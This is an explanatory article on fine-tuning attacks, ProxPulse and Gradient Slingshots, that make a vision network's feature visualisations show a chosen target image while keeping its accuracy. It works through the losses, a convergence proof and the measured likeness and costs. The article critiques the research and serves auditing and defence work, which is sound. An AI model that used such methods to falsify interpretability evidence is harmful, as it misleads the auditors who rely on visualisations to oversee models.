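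Finding the weakest image in the ball is an optimisation problem in itself, and solving it properly at every training step would be very slow. Nanfack and colleagues replace it with an estimate. Write ℓ(x) for the logarithm above. Close to the target, ℓ is nearly linear:

ℓ(t + ε) ≈ ℓ(t) + ε · ∇ℓ(t)

Among all changes ε of length ρ or less, the one that increases the right-hand side most has length ρ and points along the gradient:

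ε = ρ ∇ℓ(t) / ‖∇ℓ(t)‖

A single gradient step from the target therefore gives approximately the weakest nearby image, and the network trains on that image. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that takes a similar step in the weights to find the worst nearby network.

The researchers attacked all the channels of a layer together and used two target photographs. With only one target, some of the synthetic images changed little.

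### What ProxPulse did to the pictures

Fine-tuning changed both the top natural images and the synthetic visualisations in AlexNet's conv4 and conv5 layers and in an early layer of ResNet-50. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time, and the loss was spread over most classes, at least in the conv5 attack.

The synthetic visualisations of a layer became nearly alike. Nanfack and colleagues computed the CLIP similarity between every pair in the layer, and the average was 0.983 on conv5, 0.988 on conv4 and 0.975 on the ResNet-50 layer. Most synthetic visualisations have fairly high CLIP similarity anyway. As a baseline, the average after push-down, which hardly affects synthetic images, was 0.872 on conv5 and 0.870 on conv4. The researchers left out visualisations that came out as noise, which some channels produce even in the original network.

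These figures measure how much the visualisations resemble one another, not how much they resemble the target. The paper judges resemblance to the targets by visual inspection and reports only some similarities. It also notes that conv4 and conv5 produced different patterns for the same targets. Each layer's visualisation probably approximates the targets using textures and shapes that the layer already represents. If the attack had stored the target photographs in the network, the two layers would probably show the same picture.

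The result also holds for larger networks. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026), the journal version of the work, again reports accuracy losses below 1%, in tests that include ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. In the preprint, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.52% for DenseNet-201 and by about 0.01 percentage points for ResNet-152, where one of the channels shown did not follow the common pattern.

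### Did only the picture change?

ProxPulse changed the feature visualisations, but this meets Geirhos and colleagues' verbal definition of failure only if the units still behave as they did before. Kendall's τ helps to check this, because the share of image pairs that have swapped order is (1 − τ)/2. For example, a τ of 0.5 means that a quarter of all pairs have swapped.

| Attacked layer | Accuracy before and after | CLIP similarity among visualisations | Kendall's τ | Pairs in reversed order |
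|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 56.52% → 56.0% | 0.983 | 0.746 | 13% |
| AlexNet conv4 | 56.52% → 55.7% | 0.988 | −0.276 | 64% |
| ResNet-50, early layer | 80.3% → 79.62% | 0.975 | −0.377 | 69% |

After fine-tuning, the average channel in conv4 and in ResNet-50 ranks most pairs of images in the opposite order. Nanfack and colleagues accept that the conv4 channels' behaviour has probably changed. If so, the attack has changed the channels as well as their visualisations, and the new visualisations may accurately show what the channels now do.

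High accuracy is no evidence that a channel still detects the same thing, because fine-tuning also adjusts the later layers, which can compensate for a change in the channel. Suppose a channel's activation h lies between 0 and 10, and the next layer computes 2h from it. After fine-tuning, the channel might output h′ = 10 − h, and the next layer might compute 20 − 2h′, which is again 2h. The network's outputs, and therefore its accuracy and distillation loss, are unchanged, but the channel's ranking of images is reversed, with a τ of −1.

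The conv5 results better support the view that only the visualisation changed. Conv5 channels kept more of their ranking under ProxPulse than under push-down (τ = 0.530) or push-up (τ = 0.654). The researchers conclude that the attack changed these channels only slightly, and when they pruned the network to the connections that mattered most for one channel, its old visualisation largely returned. But ProxPulse still reversed 13% of pairs, well above the roughly 1.5% that ordinary fine-tuning reverses. The channels' top natural images also changed more in content under ProxPulse (CLIP-δ = 0.364) than under push-down, which matters to an auditor even where τ stays high.

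The same doubt applies to push-down and push-up. After a successful push-up, the channel does respond more to goldfish than to peacocks, so its top natural images accurately show what activates it most. They mislead only someone who assumes that these few images represent how the channel responds to all the others.

The AlexNet results do show that the visualisations are unreliable in another sense. All the information that reaches AlexNet's output passes through conv4. If its channels all responded to the same thing, as their visualisations suggest, the network could hardly distinguish 1,000 classes with 55.7% accuracy. Many of them must therefore respond differently to photographs although their visualisations are almost the same, as the formula of Geirhos and colleagues describes. This holds whether or not each channel still detects what it did before fine-tuning. The argument is weaker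 for ResNet-50, which has connections that carry information around the attacked layer.

Bareeva and colleagues object that, because ProxPulse preserves only the network's outputs, it is unclear whether the attack changes the explanation or the representation behind it. The τ values suggest that the answer depends on the layer. Their method, Gradient Slingshots, adds the activations of the attacked layer to the preservation loss. It did better than ProxPulse in their test on an output unit of ResNet-50.

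They also object that nothing in ProxPulse connects the ball around the target with the place where the optimiser starts, so there is no theoretical guarantee that gradient ascent will reach the ball. This objection is serious because the ball is so small. Nanfack and colleagues set ρ to 0.02, measured as the length of the whole change. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values of an ImageNet-sized image, that is about a hundredth of one brightness level out of 255. Every image in the ball looks exactly like the target, and random noise is very far from all of them. The visualisations changed anyway, so the higher activations must extend well beyond the ball, probably because a channel that responds strongly to the target also responds to other images with similar textures.

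## How can the optimiser be led from noise to the target?

ProxPulse raises a unit's activation around the target but does not guide the optimiser there. Gradient Slingshots (Bareeva et al., final version presented at NeurIPS 2025) also shapes the route from the starting point to the target, which is possible because the starting point is predictable. Standard visualisation libraries begin with random noise that averages zero, and zero in the usual Fourier coordinates represents a uniform grey image, so almost every run begins close to plain grey.

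Starting from noise, the optimiser passes through images that look nothing like photographs. Accuracy tests and the unit's top natural images don't include such images, so a change in the unit's response to them would go unnoticed. The attacker can therefore change how the unit responds along the optimiser's route while trying to preserve its response to photographs. Unlike the constructions of Geirhos and colleagues, this requires no added units.

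### A slope that leads to the target

Let q stand for the numbers that the optimiser adjusts, which may be pixel values or wave strengths. Let q_t be the target image in the same coordinates, and f(q) the unit's activation on the image that q describes. Gradient ascent follows the gradient of f, so Bareeva and colleagues begin by writing down the gradient they want:

∇f(q) = γ(q_t − q)

The difference q_t − q points from the current image to the target, and the positive number γ sets how steep the slope is. The gradient therefore points straight at the target from any starting image. It shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance and reaches zero at the target, so the optimiser slows down as it approaches and then stops. By contrast, the gradient of the input-sized filter used by Geirhos and colleagues never shrinks.

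To find an activation with this gradient, one integrates. For a single coordinate, the slope γ(q_t − q) integrates to −(γ/2)(q_t − q)² plus a constant, and adding up all the coordinates gives

f(q) = C − (γ/2)‖q_t − q‖²

This function is shaped like a dome that peaks at the target. The constant C sets the height of the peak and doesn't affect the gradient. The target doesn't have to be the image that activates the unit most, because gradient ascent can end on a lower peak.

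A unit with this activation everywhere would be useless to the network, since it would only measure how close an image is to the target. The dome therefore has to be confined to the images the optimiser will pass through.

### The tunnel

Bareeva and colleagues define those places with two balls. The starting zone, which they call the "slingshot zone", surrounds the average starting point and should be large enough to contain the likely starts. The landing zone surrounds the target. The tunnel consists of every point on every straight line from one zone to the other:

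q = (1 − t)a + tb

where a is any point in the starting zone, b is any point in the landing zone, and t runs from 0 to 1. Both zones belong to the tunnel, at t = 0 and t = 1. If they have the same radius, the tunnel has the shape of a capsule.

The ideal altered unit follows the dome formula inside the tunnel and keeps its original activation everywhere else.

In an early version of the method, which had no tunnel, Bareeva and colleagues trained the unit only in the two zones and set γ to 1/η, where η is the auditor's step size. The first step then moves q by ηγ(q_t − q), which equals q_t − q, so the image should jump from noise to the target in one step, hence the method's name. But many auditors use gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit. A shortened first step could end between the two zones, where training had not specified the gradient. Clipping removed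 the target from the visualisation on a small network for handwritten digits, but made little difference on a network for small colour photographs. In the later version, training also specifies the gradient in a tunnel between the zones, to guide optimisers that take many short steps.

If the target is the same as the average starting point, as with a plain grey image, the tunnel shrinks to a single ball. Bareeva and colleagues note that this leaves little protection against random transformations of the image.

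The paper describes the altered region as distinct from natural images. This is true of most of the route but not necessarily of its end, because the target may itself be a photograph, such as the one of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball used in one experiment. This conflicts only slightly with the paper's description, because the landing zone was so narrow that it contained only near-copies of that photograph. The researchers also included other photographs of Dalmatians among the images on which they tried to preserve the network's activations.

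### Why the optimiser arrives

According to the paper's convergence lemma, the image converges to the target in an idealised case. In this case, the optimiser starts in the starting zone and uses plain gradient ascent without random transformations, the unit follows the dome formula exactly throughout the tunnel, and the step size η is smaller than 1/γ.

The proof is by induction. The first image q₀ lies in the starting zone and so in the tunnel. Now suppose that the image after i steps, qᵢ, is also in the tunnel. Its gradient is then γ(q_t − qᵢ), and the next image is

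qᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ + ηγ(q_t − qᵢ) = (1 − ηγ)qᵢ + ηγq_t

Because ηγ lies between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of qᵢ and q_t, so the new image lies on the straight line between the old image and the target.

Each new image also has to be in the tunnel, or the gradient at the next step could be anything. Bareeva and colleagues argue that this holds because the tunnel contains every line from the starting zone to the landing zone. That argument covers only the first step, because qᵢ may have left the starting zone afterwards. The later images are still in the tunnel because every step goes directly towards the target. All the images therefore lie on the line from q₀ to q_t, which runs from the starting zone to the landing zone and so is in the tunnel by definition.

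It remains to show that the steps get all the way there. Subtracting q_t from both sides of the update gives

qᵢ₊₁ − q_t = (1 − ηγ)(qᵢ − q_t)

so each step multiplies the distance to the target by 1 − ηγ. If d₀ is the distance at the start, the distance after n steps is

dₙ = (1 − ηγ)ⁿ d₀

which tends to zero as n grows.

The step-size condition is slightly stricter than convergence on a perfect dome requires. When ηγ is exactly 1, the first step lands on the target. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots but ends closer to the target, so the image converges if the landing zone is wide enough to contain the overshoot. Above 2, each step takes the image further from the target.

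### An example in two dimensions

Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the method with a network whose inputs are points in a plane. One class lies within a distance of 2 from the origin, and the other forms a ring between distances 4 and 5. The network has five layers of 100 neurons each and classifies the test points perfectly. They steer the visualisation of the output neuron that gives the probability of the inner class.

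The starting zone is centred on (15, −20) and the landing zone on (20, −10), both with radius 4. The tunnel between them is far from the data, since all of it is more than 18 from the origin and every data point is within 5.

The target is 5 to the right of the starting point and 10 above it, so the distance between them is √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.18. The paper uses γ = 0.025, so the wanted gradient at the start is 0.025 × (5, 10) = (0.125, 0.25). With an illustrative step size of 10, the first step moves the point by (1.25, 2.5), and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − 10 × 0.025 = 0.75.

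| Step | Position | Length of gradient | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (15, −20) | 0.280 | 11.18 |
| 1 | (16.25, −17.50) | 0.210 | 8.39 |
| 2 | (17.19, −15.63) | 0.157 | 6.29 |
| 5 | (18.81, −12.37) | 0.066 | 2.65 |
| 10 | (19.72, −10.56) | 0.016 | 0.63 |

The exact starting point hardly matters. The furthest point in the starting zone is 15.18 from the target, and ten steps from there bring the optimiser within 0.86 of the target.

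This network can't reproduce the ideal dome that these numbers describe. The dome rises by 0.0125 × 125 = 1.56 between the starting point and the target, but a probability can rise by at most 1. The trained slope must therefore be gentler than intended over at least part of the route. Even so, the altered neuron had a roughly parabolic shape in the tunnel, its activations on the training points were largely unchanged, and gradient ascent from the starting zone led to the chosen point. A weaker gradient in the right direction still leads to the target, only more slowly.

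### Training a network to have this slope

Training a network on the finished picture would require calculating how each change of the weights affects every step of the visualisation. Gradient Slingshots avoids this by training the gradient at each point of the tunnel separately. If the gradient is right everywhere the optimiser can be, every step is right, so training doesn't require running the visualisation.

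Bareeva and colleagues draw random points from the tunnel and compare the unit's actual gradient at each with the wanted one. The manipulation loss is the average of

‖∇f(q) − γ(q_t − q)‖²

over these points. Suppose that the unit in the two-dimensional example had the gradient (0.1, 0.05) at the starting point. The wanted gradient is (0.125, 0.25), so the error is (−0.025, −0.2) and this point adds about 0.041 to the sum. Bareeva and colleagues compare the approach to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation at sampled points.

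The loss already contains a derivative, the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, so training must differentiate again, this time with respect to the weights. Second derivatives take more computation and work badly with some architectures. A ReLU, for example, has a corner at zero where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the second derivative does not capture the effect of moving that corner. In the early version, Bareeva and colleagues temporarily replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function of nearly the same shape.

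They also offer a manipulation loss without second derivatives, which compares the height of the dome instead of its slope. It is the average of

(f(q) + (γ/2)‖q_t − q‖² − C)²

over the same kind of sample. This loss is zero when the activation equals the dome formula at every sampled point. Unlike the gradient version, it requires a definite value for C, so it fixes how strongly the target activates the unit.

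The slopes can be wrong even when the heights are nearly correct. In the two-dimensional example, a ripple that rises and falls by 0.01 over a distance of 0.1 would hardly affect this loss. But its slope would reach 0.63, more than twice the 0.28 that the attacker wants at the start, and it could reverse the optimiser's direction. Bareeva and colleagues found the height version less effective in convolutional networks, but they used it for two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Altering one of the transformers took about a minute, while altering ResNet-50 with the gradient version took about three hours, although the transformer also went through fewer rounds of training.

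The other part of the objective is meant to keep the unit and its neighbours as they were on photographs. Let g(x) stand for the activations of the whole layer on photograph x, and let a star mark the altered network. The preservation loss is the average over photographs of

w‖f\*(x) − f(x)‖² + (1 − w)‖g\*(x) − g(x)‖²

where w is between 0 and 1. The second term covers every unit in the layer, including the steered one. The first term counts the steered unit again, because the manipulation loss acts directly on that unit and is most likely to disturb it. The full objective adds the two losses, with weight α for preservation and 1 − α for manipulation.

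How much extra weight the steered neuron receives depends on whether the second term of the loss is a sum or an average over neurons. For layers of 1,000 neurons, w was usually 0.01. The formula suggests a sum, in which case the steered neuron would count only about 1% more than any other. But the text calls the loss a mean squared error, which suggests an average, and the steered neuron would then count about eleven times as much as any other. An average fits the stated purpose better.

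Unlike the distillation loss in ProxPulse, this loss can protect an intermediate layer of the network, but only if the steered unit is in that layer. In the paper's classifier experiments, the steered units are all output neurons, so the protected layer is the network's output and the earlier layers can change as freely as in ProxPulse. In one experiment on CLIP, the steered feature is in an intermediate layer.

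Ideally, the altered unit would respond as it did before to every image outside the tunnel, but the preservation loss measures this only on a sample of photographs. For ImageNet, the researchers found that 0.1% to 10% of the dataset was enough. Neither loss constrains the network on images outside the tunnel that are unlike those photographs.

### How far the proof reaches

None of the image experiments meets all the conditions of the lemma. Some of the departures are easy to accommodate, and others are covered by the experiments but not by the theory.

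Gradient clipping is the mildest of these changes, and Bareeva and colleagues used it in every image setting. It shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so on an exact dome the image still moves along the straight line to the target. The lemma requires ηγ to be below 1, but it was 1 or 10 in the three settings that used neither Adam nor random transformations. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length of 1 keeps every step no longer than η. On an exact dome, the image would therefore come within η of the target and stay there, provided that the landing zone is at least that wide.

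Adam, a widely used optimiser, does change the direction, because it divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of that coordinate's recent gradients. In the two-dimensional example, plain ascent initially moves twice as far up as to the right, while Adam would start by moving about equally far in both directions. If it continued this way, it would reach (20, −15), about 2.2 from the direct line. The tunnel extends 4 to either side of that line, so the gradient there would still point to the target. In an image with thousands of coordinates and a much narrower tunnel, Adam might leave the tunnel.

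Random transformations are harder to fit into the theory. Suppose the auditor's procedure shifts the image five pixels to the left before a step. The gradient then pulls the shifted image towards the target, which is equivalent to pulling the original image towards a copy of the target shifted five pixels to the right. Each step uses a different shift, so the image moves towards a different copy each time and, on average, towards a blurred one. This assumes that the shifted images stay in the tunnel, but a detailed picture shifted by a few pixels differs from the unshifted one at most of its edges, so it may be well outside.

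The experiments cover settings that the proof does not. Bareeva and colleagues visualised two ResNets and two vision transformers using Adam, clipping and random transformations together. The visualisations still took on features of the target, though less exactly than in small networks without transformations. They also visualised one of the altered transformers with MACO, another Fourier-based procedure, which restricts what the optimiser can change. The result was again closer to the target than to what the unit detects. Steering did not work with every combination of techniques, however. In the early version, transformations alone brought back a cat-like picture on a small network, while transformations with clipping and Adam did not.

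The experiments mostly meet the proof's condition on the starting distribution, since their standard settings draw each coordinate from noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The lemma's guarantee does not cover runs that start elsewhere, such as from a photograph. The starting zone's stated radius of 0.1 also seems too small. An image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so noise of this strength has a total length of about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. Taken literally, the radius puts the start of practically every run outside the zone, and the mismatch is greater for larger images. Perhaps the software applies the radius to each pixel separately. Otherwise, the trained slope must extend beyond the region where the researchers specified it.

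The remaining condition is that the network must fit the required function exactly. Bareeva and colleagues cite the result that a sufficiently large network can approximate this function, but that doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will find the right weights. The function is also hard to fit because it jumps from the dome to the original activation at the tunnel's wall. A network's output is continuous, so it has to smooth the jump, and near the wall the gradient may point in the wrong direction.

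The width of the landing zone makes some error tolerable. If the gradient at qᵢ is off by an amount e, the update becomes

qᵢ₊₁ = (1 − ηγ)qᵢ + ηγ(q_t + e/γ)

This is the step the optimiser would take if the target were at q_t + e/γ. As long as this displaced target is inside the landing zone, the new image stays in the tunnel, because a line between any two points of the tunnel lies inside it. If no error is longer than δ, the image ends up within about δ/γ of the true target.

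In the two-dimensional example, the tolerable error is 0.025 × 4 = 0.1, or about 36% of the initial gradient. For images, the tolerable share is much smaller. A cross of 100 white pixels, each with brightness 1, is a distance of 10 from a black image. With a landing zone of radius 0.1, the guarantee holds only for errors up to 1% of the initial gradient.

A larger landing zone would tolerate more deviation by the optimiser, but it is hard to train. In an early test on a wide version of ResNet-50, the picture resembled the target after one step, though it was noisy, and then moved away from it. Bareeva and colleagues suspected that the landing zone was too small, and explained that training a wide one takes a lot of computation in so many dimensions. The fit also depends on the network's capacity. In their tests on small colour photographs, wider networks produced visualisations closer to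 the target.

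## How close does the picture come to the target, and what does it cost?

Gradient Slingshots can make a unit's visualisation nearly a copy of the target on very small images, but at the image sizes modern classifiers use, the result has the target's content without its layout. Bareeva and colleagues measured this on convolutional networks of increasing size and on two vision transformers. In each classifier they steered one output unit, ran the visualisation procedure 100 times from different random starts, and averaged the scores.

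### From near-copies to loose likenesses

The smallest network classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers steered its "zero" unit towards a picture of a cross. The next network, VGG-9, classifies 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and they steered its "cat" unit towards an image of the word "FAKE". They describe both results as near-perfect memorisation of the target.

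The likeness was looser on larger images. When the gondola unit of a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixel images, was steered towards a photograph of a combine harvester, the picture had the target's overall composition, its colours and some cloud-like textures. ResNet-50 takes 224 by 224 pixel images. Its "wolf spider" unit, steered towards a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball, gave a picture with the dog's eyes and spotted fur and the ball's green, but in a different arrangement. Bareeva and colleagues think this is because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it responds similarly to the same parts in different places.

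| Network | Unit → target | Accuracy | AUROC | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | zero → cross | 99.67% → 98.98% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | cat → "FAKE" | 86.33% → 85.15% | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | gondola → harvester | 71.89% → 71.40% | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.34 |
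| ResNet-50, ImageNet | wolf spider → Dalmatian | 76.13% → 75.13% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | broccoli → sea lions | 76.97% → 76.06% | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.74 |

The model in the last row, a vision transformer, made the opposite kind of error. Its steered picture showed a rocky scene with figures like sea lions against a blue background, matching the target's layout but little of its detail. The other transformer was the image encoder of a CLIP model. Its steered feature responds to assault rifles, and the target was a photograph of a gentoo penguin. The new visualisation showed a different gentoo penguin in a similar pose and setting. Its CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.60 to 0.88, the largest gain in these experiments, though using a smaller CLIP model to compute the similarity may have raised the score.

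### Content and copying

The scores can be compared only within one network because they start from very different levels. Small, simple images score as similar on these measures whatever they show, so the "zero" visualisation had an LPIPS of 0.15 to the cross before any steering, far lower than any score ResNet-50 reached.

On ResNet-50, CLIP similarity rose about a third of the way from its starting value to 1, the score of a perfect match. LPIPS fell only about a seventh of the way to 0. Neither scale corresponds exactly to what people see, but one would expect this gap from a picture with the right parts in the wrong places.

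Bareeva and colleagues also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns of light and dark at matching positions and gives 1 for identical images. Of their measures, it most clearly separates copies of the target from images that only resemble it. SSIM rose from 0.04 to 0.75 for the cross, which by this measure is close to a copy, and from 0.03 to 0.33 for the word "FAKE". It rose only from 0.03 to 0.07 for the harvester and fell from 0.05 to 0.04 for the Dalmatian, which by this measure is not a copy. "Near-perfect" seems generous for the word, although a version of VGG-9 that lost about three more points of accuracy reached 0.51.

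The simplest measure, the mean squared difference between pixels, is of little use here because it can give a featureless image a lower error than a detailed one with its parts out of place. For example, if the target is a pattern of black (0) and white (1) stripes, a copy shifted by one stripe is wrong at every pixel and has an error of 1, while a plain grey image (0.5) has an error of only 0.25. On ResNet-50, the error stayed at 0.12 when steering worked and was lowest, at 0.09, in versions whose fine-tuning had ruined the network.

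An auditor has no target to compare with and only wants to know what the picture shows, so the visualisation's similarity to a text description matters more. On ResNet-50, similarity to "an image of a dalmatian" rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while similarity to "an image of a wolf spider" fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Of these two descriptions, a program that labels units by the best-matching text would now choose the wrong one. On ResNet-18, the scores after steering were almost tied, at 0.25 for the harvester and 0.24 for the gondola, although LPIPS had improved much more than on ResNet-50. This means a picture can look more like the target without clearly showing the target's subject.

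### What a closer likeness costs on ResNet-50

To find out what a likeness costs, Bareeva and colleagues altered ResNet-50 repeatedly with different preservation weights. A higher weight keeps the network closer to the original. A selection of the results:

| Preservation weight | Accuracy | AUROC | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
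| 0.90 | 76.07% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 75.77% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 52.09% | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 21.97% | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.21% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The picture did not change at 0.90. At 0.70, the network had lost about a third of a percentage point of accuracy, but the picture's CLIP similarity was still the same. The Dalmatian appeared abruptly between 0.70 and 0.64. In total, the network lost one percentage point of accuracy, or one more wrong answer for every hundred photographs.

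Accepting more damage to the network barely improved the likeness. At 0.50 the CLIP similarity was slightly higher, but LPIPS was worse and accuracy had fallen by another 3.6 points. Below 0.50 both measures worsened. At 0.20 the network classified only about a fifth of the photographs correctly, and its picture was less like the target than at 0.64. At 0.05 the network was barely better than guessing among 1,000 classes, and its picture had almost no likeness to the target.

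Training harder for the target produces a worse picture, and Bareeva and colleagues suggest two reasons. Drastic changes to the weights may create new peaks in the unit's activation, far from the target, where the optimiser gets stuck. The picture may also consist of features that gentler training preserves. ResNet-50 already has features for spotted fur and for eyes, and fine-tuning can teach the "wolf spider" unit to respond to them in the tunnel. If fine-tuning destroys those features, the optimiser can't use them to produce a Dalmatian.

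The results vary too irregularly with the weight to support fine comparisons. Accuracy was 30.19% at a weight of 0.10, higher than at 0.20. On the digit network, the likeness was good at 0.70 (LPIPS 0.07), but at 0.50 (LPIPS 0.29) it was worse than in the original network, and at 0.20 it was mostly good again (LPIPS 0.11, with large differences between runs). The paper gives a standard deviation for each likeness score, usually about 0.02 on ResNet-50, calculated from 100 visualisations of one altered network. This spread indicates that an auditor would see nearly the same picture whatever the random start, but not how much the outcome would vary if someone repeated the fine-tuning.

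### Does the unit still detect wolf spiders?

Bareeva and colleagues measured AUROC before and after steering to check that only the picture had changed. AUROC stayed at 1.00 for the wolf spider class and fell by at most 0.02 in the other classifiers. They conclude that the steered units kept their original function.

AUROC rules out the simplest alternative, that the unit has turned into a Dalmatian detector. It is harder to rule out a unit that ranks both Dalmatians and wolf spiders above everything else. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, 50,000 in all. If 200 photographs of other things, including all 50 Dalmatians, activated the unit more than every wolf spider did, AUROC would still be 1 − 200/49,950, or about 0.996, which rounds to 1.00.

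The table above shows how little AUROC changes. At a preservation weight of 0.20, AUROC was still 0.97 even though accuracy had dropped to 21.97%. The two can diverge because AUROC depends only on how one unit ranks images, while classification compares different units on the same image. If fine-tuning lowered the "wolf spider" score by 20 for every photograph, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but the network might never predict "wolf spider" again.

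In the CLIP experiment the researchers also measured how well the steered feature separates images of the target from others. Its AUROC stayed at 1.00 for assault rifles and rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.62 for gentoo penguins. The feature still detected rifles extremely well, but it now also tended to respond more strongly to penguins than to other images. The paper doesn't give this figure for Dalmatians and the "wolf spider" unit, where it would be just as informative.

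Accuracy and AUROC together are good evidence that the steered units still perform their main function. They are less informative about the earlier layers, which the preservation loss allows to change in the classifiers. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on internal representations needs more analysis.

### Other units of the same network

A single steered unit might have been a lucky choice, so the researchers steered each of the first ten output units of ResNet-50, in their standard order, towards the same Dalmatian image. These units correspond to seven fish (the tench, the goldfish, three sharks, the electric ray and the stingray), the rooster, the hen and the ostrich.

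All ten units gave similar results. CLIP similarity to the target averaged 0.53 across the original units and 0.69 across the steered ones, the same as for the wolf spider. The steered scores ranged from 0.65 for the ostrich to 0.72 for the great white shark. LPIPS ended between 0.59 and 0.61 every time. Each steered picture matched the description of a Dalmatian better than that of the unit's own class. AUROC never fell by more than 0.01, and accuracy again fell by about one point or less. For example, the network scored 75.23% after steering of the tench unit and 75.56% after steering of the rooster unit.

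This is good evidence that the "wolf spider" unit was not unusual. However, the experiment varied only the unit, not the network, layer or target. These animals have little in common with a Dalmatian, which suggests that the unit's class matters less than what the whole network can represent.

Bareeva and colleagues separately tested whether steering the "wolf spider" unit had disturbed the pictures of these ten units. For each unit, they compared a reference picture with 100 visualisations from the original network and 100 from the altered one. For nine units, the two average CLIP similarities differed by 0.03 or less. The exception was the hammerhead shark, which averaged 0.95 for the original network and 0.82 for the altered one. Its scores for the altered network also varied much more from run to run. The paper describes the units other than "wolf spider" as unaffected, which is accurate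 for nine of these ten.

None of these experiments steered several units at once. In the test on ten units, each row of results comes from a network with one false picture. Disguising a whole layer would require reconciling many such changes in the same weights, and the trade-offs of doing that with Gradient Slingshots are unknown.

### How much of a picture can a network store?

A picture can reproduce the target's exact layout only if the network can distinguish the target from all similar images. The input-sized filter of Geirhos and colleagues does this by storing every pixel of the target in its weights. An ordinary convolutional network has a limited number of small filters, and its pooling steps discard exact positions. Bareeva and colleagues therefore propose that how closely the picture resembles the target depends on the size and number of the filters relative to the image.

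The sizes of the first-layer filters fit this idea. Each filter covers about 3.2% of the image on the digit network (5 by 5 pixels), 0.9% on VGG-9, 0.2% on the ResNet-18 and 0.1% on ResNet-50, and the pictures become less like copies in the same order. But these networks also differ in depth, number of classes and visualisation procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filter size. For example, the researchers used random transformations, which blur exact layouts by themselves, on the two ResNets but not on the two smaller networks.

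An experiment with 16 versions of VGG gives clearer evidence because it uses the same images, procedure and target for every network. The networks all classify CIFAR-10, and the researchers steered the "cat" unit of each towards a photograph of a goldfish. The networks come in four depths, from 8 convolutional layers (A) to 16 (D), and four widths, where ×64 has eight times as many channels in every layer as ×8. Each cell gives the LPIPS distance to the target and then the change in accuracy in percentage points.

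| Depth | ×8 | ×16 | ×32 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8 layers) | 0.17, −50.84 | 0.08, −23.20 | 0.04, −10.16 | 0.03, −4.93 |
| B (10 layers) | 0.10, −45.01 | 0.07, −37.62 | 0.04, −5.19 | 0.02, −3.05 |
| C (13 layers) | 0.08, −38.19 | 0.03, −10.28 | 0.04, −4.64 | 0.04, −2.23 |
| D (16 layers) | 0.14, −30.47 | 0.04, −9.78 | 0.03, −4.20 | 0.02, −2.29 |

The smallest network lost more than 50 points of accuracy and still matched the target least closely. The largest lost 2.29 points and came within an LPIPS distance of 0.02 of the target. Larger networks kept more accuracy and also produced a closer likeness, so they did not simply trade one for the other. This would be expected if the target image and the network's ordinary task need the same weights, since a network with spare capacity can accommodate both.

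Width had a much larger effect than depth. Averaged over the four depths, the accuracy loss fell from 41 points at ×8 to 3 points at ×64. Averaged over the four widths, it fell from 22 points for design A to 12 for design D. But the change in width also added far more weights. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of the width, because both its inputs and its outputs multiply, so a ×64 network has about 64 times as many weights as a ×8 network, while design D has only about 60% more than design A. The experiment supports the claim that more weights help, but it isn't a fair comparison of width and depth.

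Deeper networks did not always come closer to the target. At ×8, for example, design D was further from it than design C. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that the cause may be shattered gradients, a known problem in very deep networks in which the gradient changes almost randomly between neighbouring inputs. Such a network would be harder to steer because their method works by shaping the gradient.

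The accuracy losses for small networks may be overstated. All 16 networks had the same preservation weight, 0.01, which puts nearly all the emphasis on the target. A narrow network might have kept more of its accuracy at a higher weight, perhaps with a poorer picture. The table compares the networks at only one setting, so it doesn't show the best that each could do.

### When a network can't copy, it reuses

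Bareeva and colleagues propose that ResNet-50 assembles the Dalmatian's eyes and fur from features it already has, which it could do even if it cannot store a photograph. Images with similar content produce similar activations in the middle of a network, so a unit can learn to respond to a fine-grained combination of existing features, such as a particular kind of penguin on a particular kind of background. The optimiser then finds some image with that combination. This would explain why the CLIP encoder's visualisation showed the right species in the right pose but not the same bird.

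Their results for very low preservation weights provide another test of whether a network stores the target directly or builds it from existing features, although the paper does not use them this way. A directly stored target should still be visible after fine-tuning has ruined everything else, but one built from existing features should be lost along with them.

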